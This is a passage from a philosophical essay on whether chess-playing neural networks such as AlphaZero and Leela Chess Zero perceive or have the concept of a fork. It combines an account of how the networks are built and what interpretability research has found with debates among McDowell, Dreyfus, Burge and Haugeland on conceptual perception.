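# Can a neural network see a fork? Perception, concepts and chess engines

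## Forks, threats and the networks that play chess

In chess, a fork is an attack by one piece on two or more enemy pieces at once. The defender has only one move to respond, so one of the forked pieces is often lost. Forks are among the first tactics beginners learn, and practised players tend to notice them at a glance, before calculating. Chess programs exploit forks too, and since 2017 some of the strongest have relied on neural networks that learned the game from self-play. The best known are AlphaZero, from DeepMind, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that follows AlphaZero's design.

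Whether such a network can see a fork, or has the concept of one, is partly a philosophical question because it depends on what seeing and having a concept involve. It is also partly experimental, since researchers can inspect every number inside a network. Both parts of the question need an example simple enough to keep in mind.

### One position, with and without a queen

A square's name gives its column, a to h from White's left, and its row, 1 to 8 from White's side. Suppose White has a king on g1 and a knight on b5, Black has a king on e8 and a rook on a8, and the board is otherwise empty. A knight moves two squares in a straight line and one to the side, jumping over anything in between, so it can go from b5 to c7. From there it attacks both the king and the rook. An attack on the king is a check, and Black must respond to it at once. Black cannot capture the knight, and no piece can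 block a knight's attack, so the king moves away and the knight takes the rook.

While the knight is still on b5, the fork is only a threat, meaning something harmful that a player could do next if the opponent did nothing about it. The knight attacks no black piece from b5. If it is Black's turn, Black can meet the threat by moving the king to d7, where it guards c7. Moving the rook to c8 also guards c7, but then the knight can fork the same two pieces from d6.

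A fork is effective if it also wins something against best play, and this one wins a little. After the knight captures the rook on a8, the black king can trap the knight in the corner, so White may end up trading a knight for a rook, three points for five on the usual scale. The game is then a draw. A king and knight cannot force checkmate even if the knight survives, so White benefits mainly by removing the rook, the only piece that could have beaten him.

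If Black also has a queen on d8, the knight can still jump to c7 and attack the king and rook, but the queen can take it. Queens can move diagonally, and c7 is diagonally next to d8.

| After the knight reaches c7 | No black queen | Black queen on d8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Placement | White king g1, knight c7; Black king e8, rook a8 | The same, plus the queen |
| What the knight attacks | King and rook | King and rook |
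| What attacks the knight | Nothing | The queen |
| Result with best play | White wins the rook | Black wins the knight |

The table separates three levels of fact about a position. The first is placement, or which piece stands on which square. The second is attack relations, which depend on placement, the rules of movement and whether anything stands in the way. The third is what a player can win, which depends on the replies and the replies to those, and can take a lot of calculation to work out in a full position. Attack relations are enough to identify a fork, but judging whether it is effective requires knowing what the player can win.

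Researchers who look for forks in networks usually define them by geometry, because it is easy to program. For *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) wrote a short function for each of more than a hundred chess concepts. Their knight-fork function returns "true" if a knight attacks two pieces from among the enemy's rooks, queen and king and is not pinned (stuck shielding its own king). It returns "true" when the knight is on c7 and "false" when it is on b5, whether or not the queen is on d8. It is also narrower than the ordinary meaning of a fork, because it does not count a knight attacking two bishops. Another function comes close to the definition of a threat given above. It returns "true" if the opponent could give checkmate in one move if the player whose turn it is had to pass.

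### What goes into the network

AlphaZero's network receives the board as a stack of 8×8 grids, or planes. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) used a separate plane for each type of piece on each side, with a 1 on every square where such a piece stands and a 0 everywhere else. With White to move in the worked position, the plane for the player's own knights has a 1 at b5 and sixty-three 0s. Adding the queen changes only one digit in the planes for the current board, from 0 to 1 in the plane for enemy queens, but the jump to c7 then loses a knight instead of winning a rook.

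The full input has 119 planes. For the current position and each of the seven before it, twelve planes record the pieces and two record repetitions of the position. The other seven planes record information that the placement of the pieces doesn't show, such as whether each side can still castle. The black king on e8 and rook on a8 are on their starting squares, but their placement doesn't show whether either has moved earlier in the game. If neither has, Black may be able to castle, moving both in one turn and putting the king on c8, where it guards c7.

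A person at a chessboard has to recognise the pieces by their shape, but AlphaZero's input specifies which piece is on each square. If such a network can be said to "perceive" a fork at all, the word must refer to working out the relations between pieces from their positions, since the input does not list those relations.

Some chess networks are given information about threats. Stockfish, the engine that has long dominated computer tournaments, also evaluates positions with a network, and for Stockfish 18 its developers added "Threat Inputs", which encode which pieces are under threat. In Stockfish 19 they dropped some of these features as redundant and added others for pairs of pawns. We would learn little from finding information about threats inside a network if its programmers had put it there. AlphaZero and Leela are more interesting cases because they have to work out attack relations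 for themselves.

### From planes to moves

The AlphaZero network that McGrath and colleagues studied has 20 layers between its input and output. Each layer produces 16,384 numbers, called activations, or 256 for each square of the board. Every layer after the first copies the previous layer's activations, adds a correction computed from them, and replaces any negative result with zero. It computes the correction using convolutions, small filters that combine the numbers at a square with those at its eight neighbours.

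This design makes some chess facts easier to compute than others. The first layer applies one convolution, which moves information at most one square, and each later layer applies two, which move it at most two squares. A knight's move spans only two squares, so information can travel between the knight on c7 and its two targets by the second layer. If a bishop on g3 guarded c7 instead of the queen on d8, information about the bishop could not reach c7 before the third layer, because the bishop is four squares away along the diagonal.

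The network produces two outputs, a policy and a value, and neither contains a label for forks. The policy covers 4,672 combinations of a starting square and a type of move, including the knight's jump from b5 to c7. The program removes the illegal moves, and the policy assigns a probability to each of the rest. The value is a single number that estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

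Nor is anything in the training. The network starts with random parameters, and the program plays against itself, 44 million games of chess in the original run. Silver and colleagues supplied the rules of the game but no human games and no advice about tactics. Training then adjusts the parameters, θ, to make this quantity small:

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result of the game and v is the network's prediction of it, so the first term penalises wrong predictions. The second term compares the policy, p, with π, the move probabilities from a search. The last term discourages large parameters.

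Search, which is separate from the network, means trying out sequences of moves before choosing one. AlphaZero's search builds a tree of possible continuations. In each simulation, the program follows moves with a high policy probability, good values so far and few previous visits. When it reaches a new position, it runs the network there and uses the result to update the averages for the moves that led to that position. During training it ran 800 simulations for each move, and π reflects how often it visited each option.

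A fuller position might have the same pattern, with a knight that can fork from c7 and a queen that guards the square. An untrained network might give the jump a high probability. The search plays the move out and reaches positions where the queen has taken the knight, which the network rates poorly as its value estimates improve. Later simulations visit the jump less often, and training lowers the probability the policy gives it. Over millions of games, results that at first took a search to find become part of what the network computes in a single pass. This is a reason to expect the network to become sensitive to forks, and to the difference between good and bad ones, but it doesn't explain how the network does this.

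The name "AlphaZero" can refer to the network alone or to the network with search, and the difference matters for any claim about what it sees. The full program lost none of its 100 games against the Stockfish of the time, though it examined only about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish examined 70 million. If the full program does not put its knight on c7, the search may have played the move out and found that the queen could capture the knight. McGrath and colleagues studied the network without the search, hoping to capture the "intuitive" side of AlphaZero's play. Even a single pass through the network may involve some form of looking ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that Leela's network internally represents future best moves.

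### Leela Chess Zero

DeepMind never released AlphaZero's chess network, so much of the later research uses Leela, which volunteers develop. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Leela as an open-source recreation of AlphaZero. Like AlphaZero's network, Leela's networks take in piece placement, output a policy and a value, and learn without human games. Some of the strongest learn from stored games that an earlier Leela network played against itself, with search, rather than from new games of their own.

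The big change is in Leela's layers, which began as convolutions like AlphaZero's. Leela Chess Zero's *2022 Progress!* (2023) describes the first step, replacing the part that produces the policy with one based on attention, the mechanism behind today's language models. The developers later moved to full transformers, networks that use attention throughout. In these, each of the 64 squares has its own list of numbers, and at every layer each square can draw information directly from any other, so the bishop on g3 can affect the numbers at c7 in one step. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) attributes the older design's trouble with tactics that span the board to its reliance on neighbouring squares. The developers also let the network adjust how strongly squares are linked according to the position, so that squares a knight's or bishop's move apart can count as close.

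Monroe and colleagues measured a gain of more than 100 Elo points over a convolutional network of similar size, with both using search. A 100-point lead means scoring about 64% against the weaker side. Leela Chess Zero's *Best Networks* lists a transformer from the BT4 family as the network the project sends to engine competitions. BT4 has 15 layers and represents each square with 1,024 numbers. Monroe and colleagues also report internal features for forks and pins, but these come from a related network trained to predict human moves, so they cannot show what a network learns without human games.

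*Transformer Progress* describes a component in layer 10 of BT4 that seems to track which enemy pieces can move to a given square, but sometimes picks out the wrong piece. For the square f6 in one position, it highlights a knight on d4, which cannot move there because the two squares are a bishop's move apart. The developers believe the component relies on a shortcut. Because a black knight and a black bishop elsewhere on the board can both reach f6, it highlights any black knight or bishop that is some piece's move away, whether or not that particular piece can make the move. This is only one example, found by looking at pictures of the network's attention, but it is the sort of error to look for. The network's input correctly identifies each piece, yet the network can apparently still be wrong about what a knight attacks. If it made the same mistake about c7, it could fail to distinguish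 winning a rook from losing a knight.

### Responding to forks, representing them, having the concept

"Does the network see the fork?" runs together questions that need different evidence.

One question is whether a fork changes the network's outputs. Adding a queen on d8 makes the fork fail, but it also gives Black nine points of extra material, and almost any chess network will react to that. A fairer comparison keeps the queen on the board and moves it from d8 to h6, where it no longer guards c7. Both positions then have the same material, but the fork wins the rook only when the queen is on h6. The probability that the policy gives to the jump from b5 to c7 is a better measure of the difference than the value, because White is losing either way.

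Whether the network represents forks is a question about its activations, because a program could respond perfectly to every fork without representing forks in general, by looking up the best move in an enormous table. In interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of networks, a concept such as "White has a fork" is a function that assigns a value to each position, and researchers try to read that value from the activations. The input planes already determine whether there is a fork, so showing that the information is present isn't enough. Researchers therefore ask whether a simple method can read the value from the activations. A more demanding test is whether the network's later computations use it, since a network might carry information about forks that doesn't affect any move it recommends.

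Having the concept of a fork, in the sense philosophers usually intend, requires still more. The thinker must be able to think of things as forks, use the concept in judgement and inference, and combine it with other concepts. Someone with the concept counts a pawn attacking two rooks and a knight attacking king and queen as instances of the same thing, and can think that a fork would work if the queen were elsewhere. McGrath and colleagues used separate functions for forks by pawns, knights, bishops and rooks, and a network could encode all four without having anything that unites them.

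People can also apply the idea of a fork to a new game, so a chess player who learns shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, does not have to discover forks again. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go with a separate network for each, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on one of these games cannot play another well. Part of the obstacle is that the chess network's input has no room for shogi's 9×9 board, so this failure is not enough to conclude that the network lacks the concept of a fork. However, its success at chess is not evidence that it could apply the concept to another game.

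Seeing a fork does not fit neatly under any of these headings. It seems to require more than responding differently when a fork is present, and philosophers of perception dispute whether it requires having the concept of a fork.

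## Whether seeing a fork requires the concept of a fork

Suppose the white knight has reached c7 and a three-year-old looks at the board. She sees a knight, a king and a rook that form a fork, just as someone looking at a stranger on a train may be seeing a judge without knowing it. A club player sees the pieces as a fork. To the player, the king and rook stand out and seem to belong with the knight. The player probably also judges that there is a fork, which means taking it to be true.

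Seeing something as a fork and judging that it is one usually go together, but each can happen without the other. A player who reads "knight to c7, forking king and rook" in a newspaper column judges that there is a fork without seeing one. A player who knows that a diagram contains a misprint may see a fork in it but not judge that there was one in the game.

Philosophers agree that the child can see the pieces without the concept of a fork, but needs the concept to judge that there is a fork. The dispute is about seeing the pieces as a fork. Some philosophers doubt that this is really seeing, and those who accept that it is disagree about whether it draws on the concept.

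### Whether a fork can look like a fork

The content of a perception is how it presents things as being, and the perception is accurate if things are that way. Philosophers generally agree that vision can present colours, shapes and positions. They disagree about whether it can also present "high-level" properties, such as being a pine tree or being sad. Being a fork would be one of these, since it depends on rules of movement that are not visible on the board.

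Susanna Siegel gave a well-known argument for high-level perception in "Which Properties Are Represented in Perception?" (2006). She imagines someone hired to cut down the pines in a mixed wood. At first this person needs help to tell which trees are pines, but after some weeks can spot them immediately. Looking at the same trees is now a different experience. Siegel argues that the best explanation is a change in the visual experience itself. She then argues that a change in the experience means a change in what it presents, and that it now presents certain trees as pines.

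The same argument works for chess. A person might see the knight on c7 before their first lesson and again after a year at a chess club. The same light reaches their eyes both times, but the fork is immediately obvious only the second time. By Siegel's reasoning, the player's visual experience now presents the pieces as a fork.

Philosophers who think we see only shapes, colours and positions can resist the claim that a trained player sees the fork in several ways. Training may change where the player looks, so that the eyes go straight from the knight to e8 and a8. The player may judge that there is a fork so quickly that the judgement feels like part of the seeing. Or the player's vision may have learned to group the three pieces into a shape, a shallow V across a8, c7 and e8 with the knight at its point.

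The geometry of a knight fork is so simple that the player may see only a V, which is a more serious rival explanation than any similar one would be for pines. But a V is not enough for a fork, because if a bishop stood on c7 instead of the knight, the V would remain but the bishop would attack neither piece. A defender of the simpler view can reply that the player sees a V with a horse's head at the point. A better test would therefore keep every shape the same and change the rules.

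Suppose two friends agree that for one game the knights will move like bishops. The knight on c7 now attacks neither the king nor the rook, and both friends know it. If the position still looks like a fork to them, that look can't be a judgement, because they judge that there is no fork. Similarly, in the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length, with arrowheads pointing inwards on one and outwards on the other, look unequal even to people who have measured them. If the look of a fork disappeared as soon as the friends changed the rule, it would be more likely that they had only ever judged the position to be a fork.

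I expect the look would persist, at least for a few moves, but that would not prove Siegel right. Habits of thought persist too, as when someone keeps reaching for a light switch that an electrician has moved. The players might also still be seeing the V with a horse's head, which they have associated with forks for years. The thought experiment can help us separate seeing from judging, but we can't use it to determine whether the players see a fork or only a familiar shape. High-level perception of forks is therefore possible but not established.

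### McDowell's conceptualism

If a fork can look like a fork, can it look that way to someone who lacks the concept? Conceptualists hold that perceptual content draws on concepts the perceiver has, and nonconceptualists hold that it need not. The most influential conceptualist, John McDowell, author of *Mind and World* (1994), thinks that concepts already operate in experience, not only in the judgements people base on it (Zahavi 2012, *Mindedness, mindlessness and first-person authority*).

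McDowell's main argument is that an experience without conceptual content might cause a belief but could not justify it. He calls the view that it could the Myth of the Given. A player who believes there is a fork can defend the belief by saying "I can see it". If McDowell is right, and if the player's experience presents the pieces as a fork, then only someone with the concept of a fork can have that experience.

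A nonconceptualist can reply that evidence does not need conceptual content. A photograph of the board is a good reason to believe that the knight is on c7, even though the camera that took it has no concepts. McDowell could answer that the photograph is a reason only for someone who can interpret it. But then the player may need the concept of a fork only to interpret the experience, and could have the experience without the concept.

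McDowell later moved some way in this direction. In "Avoiding the Myth of the Given", he considers someone who sees a bird and knows at once that it is a cardinal. The experience makes the bird visually present, and an ability to recognise cardinals lets the person identify it, so the concept of a cardinal need not be part of what the experience presents. By the same reasoning, a player's experience could present the pieces and their arrangement, and the player could then recognise the fork without inference. McDowell still thought the experience was conceptual in form, but on this later view a conceptualist no longer has to say that the concept of a fork shapes how the board looks.

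Another argument for nonconceptualism comes from Gareth Evans, who pointed out in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that people can see far more shades of colour than they have colour concepts for. McDowell replied that someone who sees an unfamiliar shade can think of it as "that shade", and has a concept of it as long as they can keep it in mind.

This argument from fineness of grain has little to do with forks, which have a name and don't come in fine shades, but it fits other parts of chess better. *Intelligence without representation* (Dreyfus, 2002) cites an estimate that a master can distinguish roughly 50,000 types of position, far more than chess players have names for. McDowell could say that the master thinks of each as "this type of position". But if recognising a type again were enough to have a concept of it, any animal or machine that sorted positions consistently would have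 thousands of chess concepts, which is not what McDowell had in mind.

The other argument is about animals and infants. Dreyfus (2006), in *Overcoming the myth of the mental*, asks how perception can be entirely conceptual when people seem to share basic perceptual capacities with infants and higher animals. If a cat has no concepts and sees a gap in a fence in the same way a person does, the person's seeing does not depend on concepts either. McDowell denies that they see it in the same way. According to Zahavi, McDowell distinguishes sentience, which animals and infants have, from experience, which requires concepts and comes with learning a language. Zahavi objects that this makes it hard to understand how an infant becomes an adult with experiences.

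I find the argument from animals and infants persuasive for seeing gaps in fences, and for seeing a knight as a solid object in a certain place, but it doesn't extend easily to forks. Nobody is born able to see what a knight attacks, and people usually learn to see it by being taught the rules in words. Basic perception could therefore be nonconceptual even if seeing a fork requires concepts.

### The chess master

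Hubert Dreyfus made chess one of his main examples of skill that works without concepts, even though chess players are famous for thinking. In *Intelligence without representation*, he describes how a player improves. A novice learns a numerical value for each piece and follows rules, such as exchanging whenever the captured pieces are worth more than the lost ones. A grandmaster feels what the best move is, no longer needing the rules, and can play at five to ten seconds a move without much loss of quality. On this account, a novice finds the fork by checking the squares a knight can reach, while a grandmaster is drawn to c7 without having to check.

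His debate with McDowell led him to a stronger claim. In *Response to McDowell*, Dreyfus (2007) argues that experts fully absorbed in what they are doing do not see things *as* anything. Someone leaving a room does not see the doorknob as a doorknob, even though their hand shapes itself to fit it. Dreyfus also recalls a grandmaster who said that under extreme time pressure his arm sometimes made a move before he could take in the position. Dreyfus thought that experts start to monitor themselves when something goes wrong, and that this makes their play merely competent.

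If this is right, the absorbed grandmaster responds to the fork without seeing it as a fork, so the example doesn't directly support the idea that seeing-as can be nonconceptual. The evidence for the example is also weak. The story about the arm is one player's remark, and the arm may have been playing a move he had planned while his opponent was thinking.

McDowell replied that people can use concepts without stepping back to reflect. According to a review of the debate in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks even a chess master absorbed in the game understands his own moves and can explain them afterwards. Dreyfus thought such explanations proved little, just as finding the refrigerator light on whenever you open the door doesn't show that it is always on. The reviewer thinks McDowell has not adequately answered this objection. Experts can often give reasons for what they did, but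 banal explanations miss the fine detail that guided the action, and more elaborate ones may be reconstructions.

For forks, though, banal explanations can be fairly good. "It forks the king and rook, and the queen has left d8" states exactly why the move works. An experimenter can check whether the explanation is also true of the player by putting the queen back on d8 and seeing whether the player still jumps to c7. If the player's moves keep matching the stated reasons as the position changes, the reasons were not just made up afterwards. This would not completely satisfy Dreyfus, since a trained response could also depend on where the queen is.

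In *Troubles with anti-intellectualism*, Alva Noë argues that Dreyfus and the people he criticises both mistakenly assume that concepts can only work through explicit judgement. A baseball player acts in the light of the rules without thinking about them, because the rules are there to consult and the players care about applying them correctly. Noë also thinks that a chess master who can only point at the board and say that this situation requires this move has given a perfectly good reason.

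Noë also uses this idea against Gareth Evans, who argued that experience is not conceptual because the Müller-Lyer lines look unequal even to someone who judges them equal. Noë replies that an experience and a judgement can conflict only if they have the same kind of content, so if one is conceptual, the other is too. I don't think this follows, because two representations conflict whenever they can't both be accurate. A map can conflict with a written description of a route even though the map is not made of sentences.

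Barbara Montero and Cory Evans, a philosopher and a chess master, argued against Dreyfus's account of chess in 2011. They held that even intuitive chess is rational, because players can state the reasons behind their intuitions. As Gobet (2017) explains in *Three views on expertise*, they argue that experts consciously use rules of thumb, from "control the centre" to very specific advice about where to put a rook in one variation of an opening. In their example, a player instantly sees that a sacrifice will lead to checkmate. The player sees this because they recognise the opening, the Yugoslav Attack against the Dragon Sicilian, and know that the sacrifice works in such positions. The example shows that a player can sometimes state the reason behind an instant insight, but not that this is always possible.

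The psychologist and strong chess player Fernand Gobet replied in *Concepts without intuition lose the game* (2012) that both sides were too extreme. He thinks that expert play combines intuition with deliberate search, and that both depend on perception. Players have learned chunks, which are familiar groups of pieces seen as one unit, and have linked many of them to moves. Some of these links began as explicit rules, while others formed without the player ever being conscious of them. A player could use these unconscious links to exploit some forks without thinking of them as forks.

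Gobet also separates how experts choose a move from how they justify it. In *Three views on expertise*, he cites a 2008 experiment he ran with Bilalić and McLeod, which gave chess experts a position with a familiar solution and a better, unusual one. The players found the familiar solution and then said they were looking for a better one, but their eye movements showed that they kept looking at the parts of the board that mattered for the solution they already had. This is a problem for Montero and Evans, who trust players' reports of their own thinking, and equally for Dreyfus's account of the grandmaster.

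The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Dreyfus and Rousse (2018) complain that Gobet misrepresented Dreyfus's view, which allows experts to deliberate when they are unsure what to do. And nobody in the debate denies that strong players understand a lot at a glance. In *Intuition in chess*, 63 players, from candidate masters to world-class players, evaluated positions they saw only briefly. Differences in skill accounted for 44% of the variation in their errors. The two sides still disagree about whether that quick understanding is conceptual, and the accuracy of players' evaluations can't settle the question.

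One-minute chess is the hardest case for the view that chess players are always thinking. Each player has a minute for the whole game, which is a second and a half per move in a forty-move game. In *How fast can you think?* (Oxford University Press, 2016), Montero describes asking four strong players to think aloud while playing such games online. They talked almost without stopping, though they had expected talking to slow them down too much. They beat slightly weaker opponents, lost to slightly stronger ones, and felt that they had played at least as well as usual. In *Chess and the conscious mind* (2018), Montero uses two small studies of this sort to argue that, contrary to both Dreyfus and McDowell, fast chess involves conscious deliberation.

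Four players is a tiny sample, and Montero herself says that speaking may have made the thoughts conscious. But one player said, "If he plays D5 I get into a Leningrad-y thing", and did not want that. The Leningrad is a set-up in the Dutch Defence, a chess opening. Within a few seconds, the player had applied a concept to a position that was not on the board and used it to decide between moves. This is strong evidence that players can use concepts in very fast chess. It does not settle whether concepts also affect how the board looks, since the player could have seen the position first and thought about it a moment later.

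### What having the concept might require

Part of the trouble is that Dreyfus and McDowell both have demanding requirements for having a concept. Temple (2017) points out in *Answering Dreyfus's Challenge* that both tie it to mastering the use of a word. Philosophers have proposed other requirements, which lead to quite different tests for having the concept of a fork.

The least demanding ability is discrimination, which means telling forks from everything else, including near misses. If the black rook were on b8 instead of a8, the knight on c7 would give check but would not attack the rook. Even if a network sorts a set of examples as we do, it may be using a different category, because any set of examples has indefinitely many things in common. Dreyfus raised this problem about neural networks in 2002. We may only discover the difference when the network meets an unusual case. The component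 of Leela's network that seems to confuse what a knight attacks with what a bishop attacks could be an example.

A stricter requirement is that one can use the concept in inference. Someone with the concept can conclude from the fork on c7 that Black can't save the rook by moving the king, and that the fork would fail if a black piece could capture the knight. They can also give the fork as their reason for playing the move.

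Gareth Evans's generality constraint is stricter still. If someone can think that *a* is F, they must also be able to think that *a* is G, for every property G that they have an idea of. A player who can think "the knight is forking two pieces" and "the bishop is trapped" must also be able to think that the bishop is forking two pieces and the knight is trapped. These thoughts need not be true or useful. The idea is that thoughts are made of reusable parts, and that someone who could think a thought only as a whole would not have the concepts in it.

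Elisabeth Camp defends a weaker version in "Putting Thoughts to Work" (2009), which requires neither every possible combination nor language. Temple summarises Camp's view of concepts as "spontaneously, systematically recombinable representations". "Spontaneously" means that thinkers must be able to use them without being prompted by something in front of them. Shea (2022), in *Concepts as plug play devices*, also stresses this ability. He notes that most research on concepts studies categorisation because experiments can easily measure it, but that people also use concepts to work out what to do about things that aren't present.

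| Requirement | What a player could do | What a machine could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discrimination | Pick out forks in new positions and reject near misses | Separate the same positions in its outputs or activations, including unusual forks |
| Use in inference | Conclude that moving the king won't save the rook, and give the fork as a reason | Use its representation of the fork to work out which piece will be lost |
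| Generality constraint | Understand "the king is forking both knights" on first hearing it, even if it is false | Encode forks in one way that combines with any attacker and any targets it can represent |
| Camp's recombination | Think that the fork would work without the queen on d8, and look for a way to lure it away | Represent a fork that is not on the board and choose moves to bring it about |

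AlphaZero's search comes close to the last of these but may not reach it. The program examines forks that are not yet on the board, but it finds them by trying promising moves and giving each imagined position to the network as if it were real. A player who wants to fork the king and rook can start from that goal and work out what would have to change. Jenner and colleagues found that Leela's network represents future best moves, which are not part of its input. But representing a future move still falls short of representing a future fork as something to aim for.

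Not everyone accepts that concepts require abilities like these. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the default view in cognitive science is that concepts are mental representations. Quilty-Dunn goes further and argues that concepts are representations of a certain sort, and that having them requires no particular mental abilities. He cites evidence that perceptual representations of objects already have a proposition-like structure, and that they develop before creatures can use them in inference. If he is right, we would find out whether a network has the concept of a fork by looking inside it for the right structure, perhaps one with separate parts for the knight, its targets and the relation of attacking.

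### Who could see a fork without the concept

If we see only shapes, colours and positions, then nobody, including grandmasters, sees a fork as a fork. What players call seeing is then quick judgement, which requires the concept of a fork. People who hold this view don't have to explain how vision could present a relation that depends on the rules of a game. But if the knight on c7 still looked like a fork to the two friends who had changed the rules, that would count against the view, unless a familiar shape or a habit of thought could explain why it looked that way.

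McDowell's original view also rules out seeing a fork without the concept, but his argument about reasons doesn't establish this. "I can see it" is a good answer even if the player recognises the fork only after seeing the pieces, as his later view allows. Quilty-Dunn's view might rule out seeing a fork without the concept for a different reason. If seeing a fork as a fork involves a representation with the right structure, anyone who sees it that way has the concept, regardless of their other abilities.

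Nonconceptualists can allow that a creature could see a fork as a fork without having the concept of a fork, but the scope for such cases depends on what they require for having a concept. If discrimination is enough, there is almost no scope, because a creature that sees forks as forks can presumably tell them from other things. Evans's and Camp's requirements are stricter and so allow more cases, though fewer than it first appears.

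A child who has done hundreds of knight-fork puzzles might spot every knight fork at a glance but notice nothing special when a pawn attacks two rooks. On Evans's account, she probably lacks the concept of a fork. But the same failure is a reason to doubt that she sees forks as forks, since she may be seeing only that a knight attacks two pieces. Evidence that someone can't generalise therefore counts against both their having the concept and their seeing the thing in question.

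Imagine another child who notices forks by every kind of piece and doesn't mistake near misses for forks, but who never thinks about a fork unless one is in front of her. She doesn't plan forks or wonder whether one would work if the queen moved. Evans and Camp would both say she lacks the concept, but nothing about her suggests she sees anything narrower than a fork. If forks can look like forks at all, I think she sees them without having the concept. The philosopher John Haugeland would want to know more about her, because he thought that seeing things in chess also requires holding them to the rules of the game.

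## Haugeland on rules, error and the perception of chess

John Haugeland, a colleague of McDowell's at Pittsburgh, used chess as a main example of a world whose objects depend on rules. A carved tower is an ornament unless people use it in the game as a rook, moving it along rows and columns. In *Having Thought*, Haugeland (1998) argued that perceiving such objects takes more than responding to them. The child who notices every fork on the board responds to forks, but Haugeland would ask whether she could be wrong about one, and what would make her wrong.

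### Responding and recognising

Anyone who recognises forks must respond to them differently from other positions. But many things respond differently to different conditions without recognising anything, as water does when it freezes on a cold night and stays liquid on a warm one. Haugeland gave two reasons why recognition requires more than responding differently.

One reason is that recognition has a definite object. When the child calls out "fork!" with the knight on c7, she is responding to a fork, but also to a knight giving check and to a V of three pieces. All of these are on the board, and her shout doesn't pick one out. The other reason is that people can recognise things wrongly, as when a player mistakes a bishop for a knight. Water can't freeze by mistake, because freezing is just what it does in the cold.

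Each reason depends on the other. If the child is looking for forks, she makes a mistake when she shouts at a V with a bishop at its point, but if she is looking for Vs, she is right. So we can't say whether she is wrong until we know what she is trying to recognise, and that is just whatever would make her shouts right or wrong.

Philosophers call a version of this difficulty the disjunction problem. Jackman, in *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*, gives the example of someone who says "deer" on seeing a deer and also on seeing a distant cow. The problem is to explain why "deer", for this person, doesn't just mean "deer or cow at a distance", which would make both uses correct.

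Suppose a number inside a chess network goes up when a white knight on c7 attacks a king on e8 and a rook on a8. It also goes up when the rook is on b8, where the knight doesn't attack it. The number may signal forks and sometimes be wrong, or it may signal both forks and near-forks and always be right. Watching it for longer won't settle which, because we can count anything else it responds to as another thing it signals.

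The component of Leela's network that seems to confuse knight moves with bishop moves has the same ambiguity. It makes mistakes if it tracks which enemy pieces can reach a square, but none if it tracks whatever its shortcut detects. Similarly, if a researcher writes a function to detect forks and it matches a network's activations in 95 positions out of 100, the other five are errors by a standard the researcher chose.

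### Information, function and constancy

Some theories hold that a state represents whatever causes it or reliably accompanies it. Adams and Maher illustrate this in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception* with a fossil thighbone of a Megalosaurus. The fossil's size and shape carry information about those of the original bone. But a fossil can't carry false information, because something gave it whatever shape it has. People can misread it, for instance by taking surrounding rock for bone, but the mistake is theirs. By the same reasoning, the number in the network carries the information that there is a fork or a near-fork, and it can't be wrong.

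Theories based on biological function do allow for error. A heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood helped animals with hearts to survive and reproduce, and a heart that doesn't pump is malfunctioning. On this view, a state represents forks if its function is to signal them, and it misrepresents when it occurs without a fork. Evolution did not give anyone a fork detector, but training could play the role of natural selection for a network. If training strengthened a response because it occurred when there were forks, the response's function would be to signal forks.

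Tyler Burge objects that being useful is different from being accurate. A quick, inaccurate sense can help an animal more than a slow, accurate one. The objection applies well to chess programs, because a program with search can tolerate false alarms. A crude signal that rises for both forks and near-forks would flag every real fork for the search, which would then discard the near-forks. Training might favour such a signal. Responding to a near-fork would then not be a malfunction, and the disjunction problem would return.

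In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Burge instead explains perception by perceptual constancy, the ability to perceive a feature of an object as the same while its effects on the senses change. A square table casts a differently shaped image on the retina from every chair in the room, but it still looks square. Frogs have constancy too. Scientists once thought that certain cells in a frog's eye made it snap at any small dark spot moving across the retina. Later work showed that frogs usually ignore a small spot caused by a large, distant object, but do snap at a large spot caused by a small, close one.

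Many different objects could produce any given retinal image. Burge argues that the visual system settles on one of them through automatic processes that favour the causes most common in the animal's surroundings. When the actual cause is uncommon, the perception is inaccurate, whether or not the mistake harms the animal.

A person looking at a real chessboard needs constancy to see the same knight from the front and from the side, but AlphaZero's network doesn't, because its input already specifies which piece is on each square. On Burge's account, the network therefore does not perceive forks, though a robot that viewed the board through a camera might perceive the pieces. This answers the question of whether the network sees a fork, but it doesn't tell us what the number inside the network represents. It doesn't help much with human players either, because shape constancy can explain how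 someone sees a horse's head from different angles, but not how they see a fork, which isn't a shape.

### Whether a system can correct itself

Adams and Maher draw on Haugeland to argue that constancy is not enough for perception. They first criticise Burge's claim that constancy separates appearance from reality. They argue that it separates two equally real things, the image on the retina and the object that causes it. Burge also denies that shivering represents anything, even though it has the function of signalling a drop in body temperature and can happen without one. The main difference is that shivering signals something inside the body, while constancy signals something outside it. Adams and Maher see no reason why distance should turn a signal into a representation.

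Their second criticism leads Adams and Maher to argue that a system represents things in its own right only if it can change its own behaviour in response to its failures to be accurate. It need not notice or correct every error, but it must be able to correct itself. If someone says that a window should be shut, the window is subject to a norm, but somebody else has to shut it, whereas a man who thinks that he should shut his mouth can do it himself.

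Constancy mechanisms fail this test because they misjudge the sizes of objects in predictable ways and cannot adjust. The Müller-Lyer illusion also persists, but someone who has measured the lines can stop relying on how long they look, so the person may pass the test even if the mechanism doesn't. Adams and Maher accept that constancy mechanisms can contribute to perception as parts of a larger system that corrects itself.

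Their test is only a necessary condition for perception. It could not also be a sufficient one, because a thermostat that recalibrates itself against a second thermometer changes its behaviour in response to its own errors, and few people would say that it perceives the temperature.

### A fork that cannot be there

To correct a mistake, a system has to discover it, but it can check its responses only against more of its own responses, which may be no better. One solution is to let the community decide, so that a person is wrong when they respond differently from everyone else. Haugeland accepted this for greetings and dance steps, where if everybody started doing a step differently, the new version would be correct. But he insisted that everyone can be wrong about an object. For example, everyone in a tournament hall can believe that a fork wins a rook because nobody has noticed the bishop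 that guards the square.

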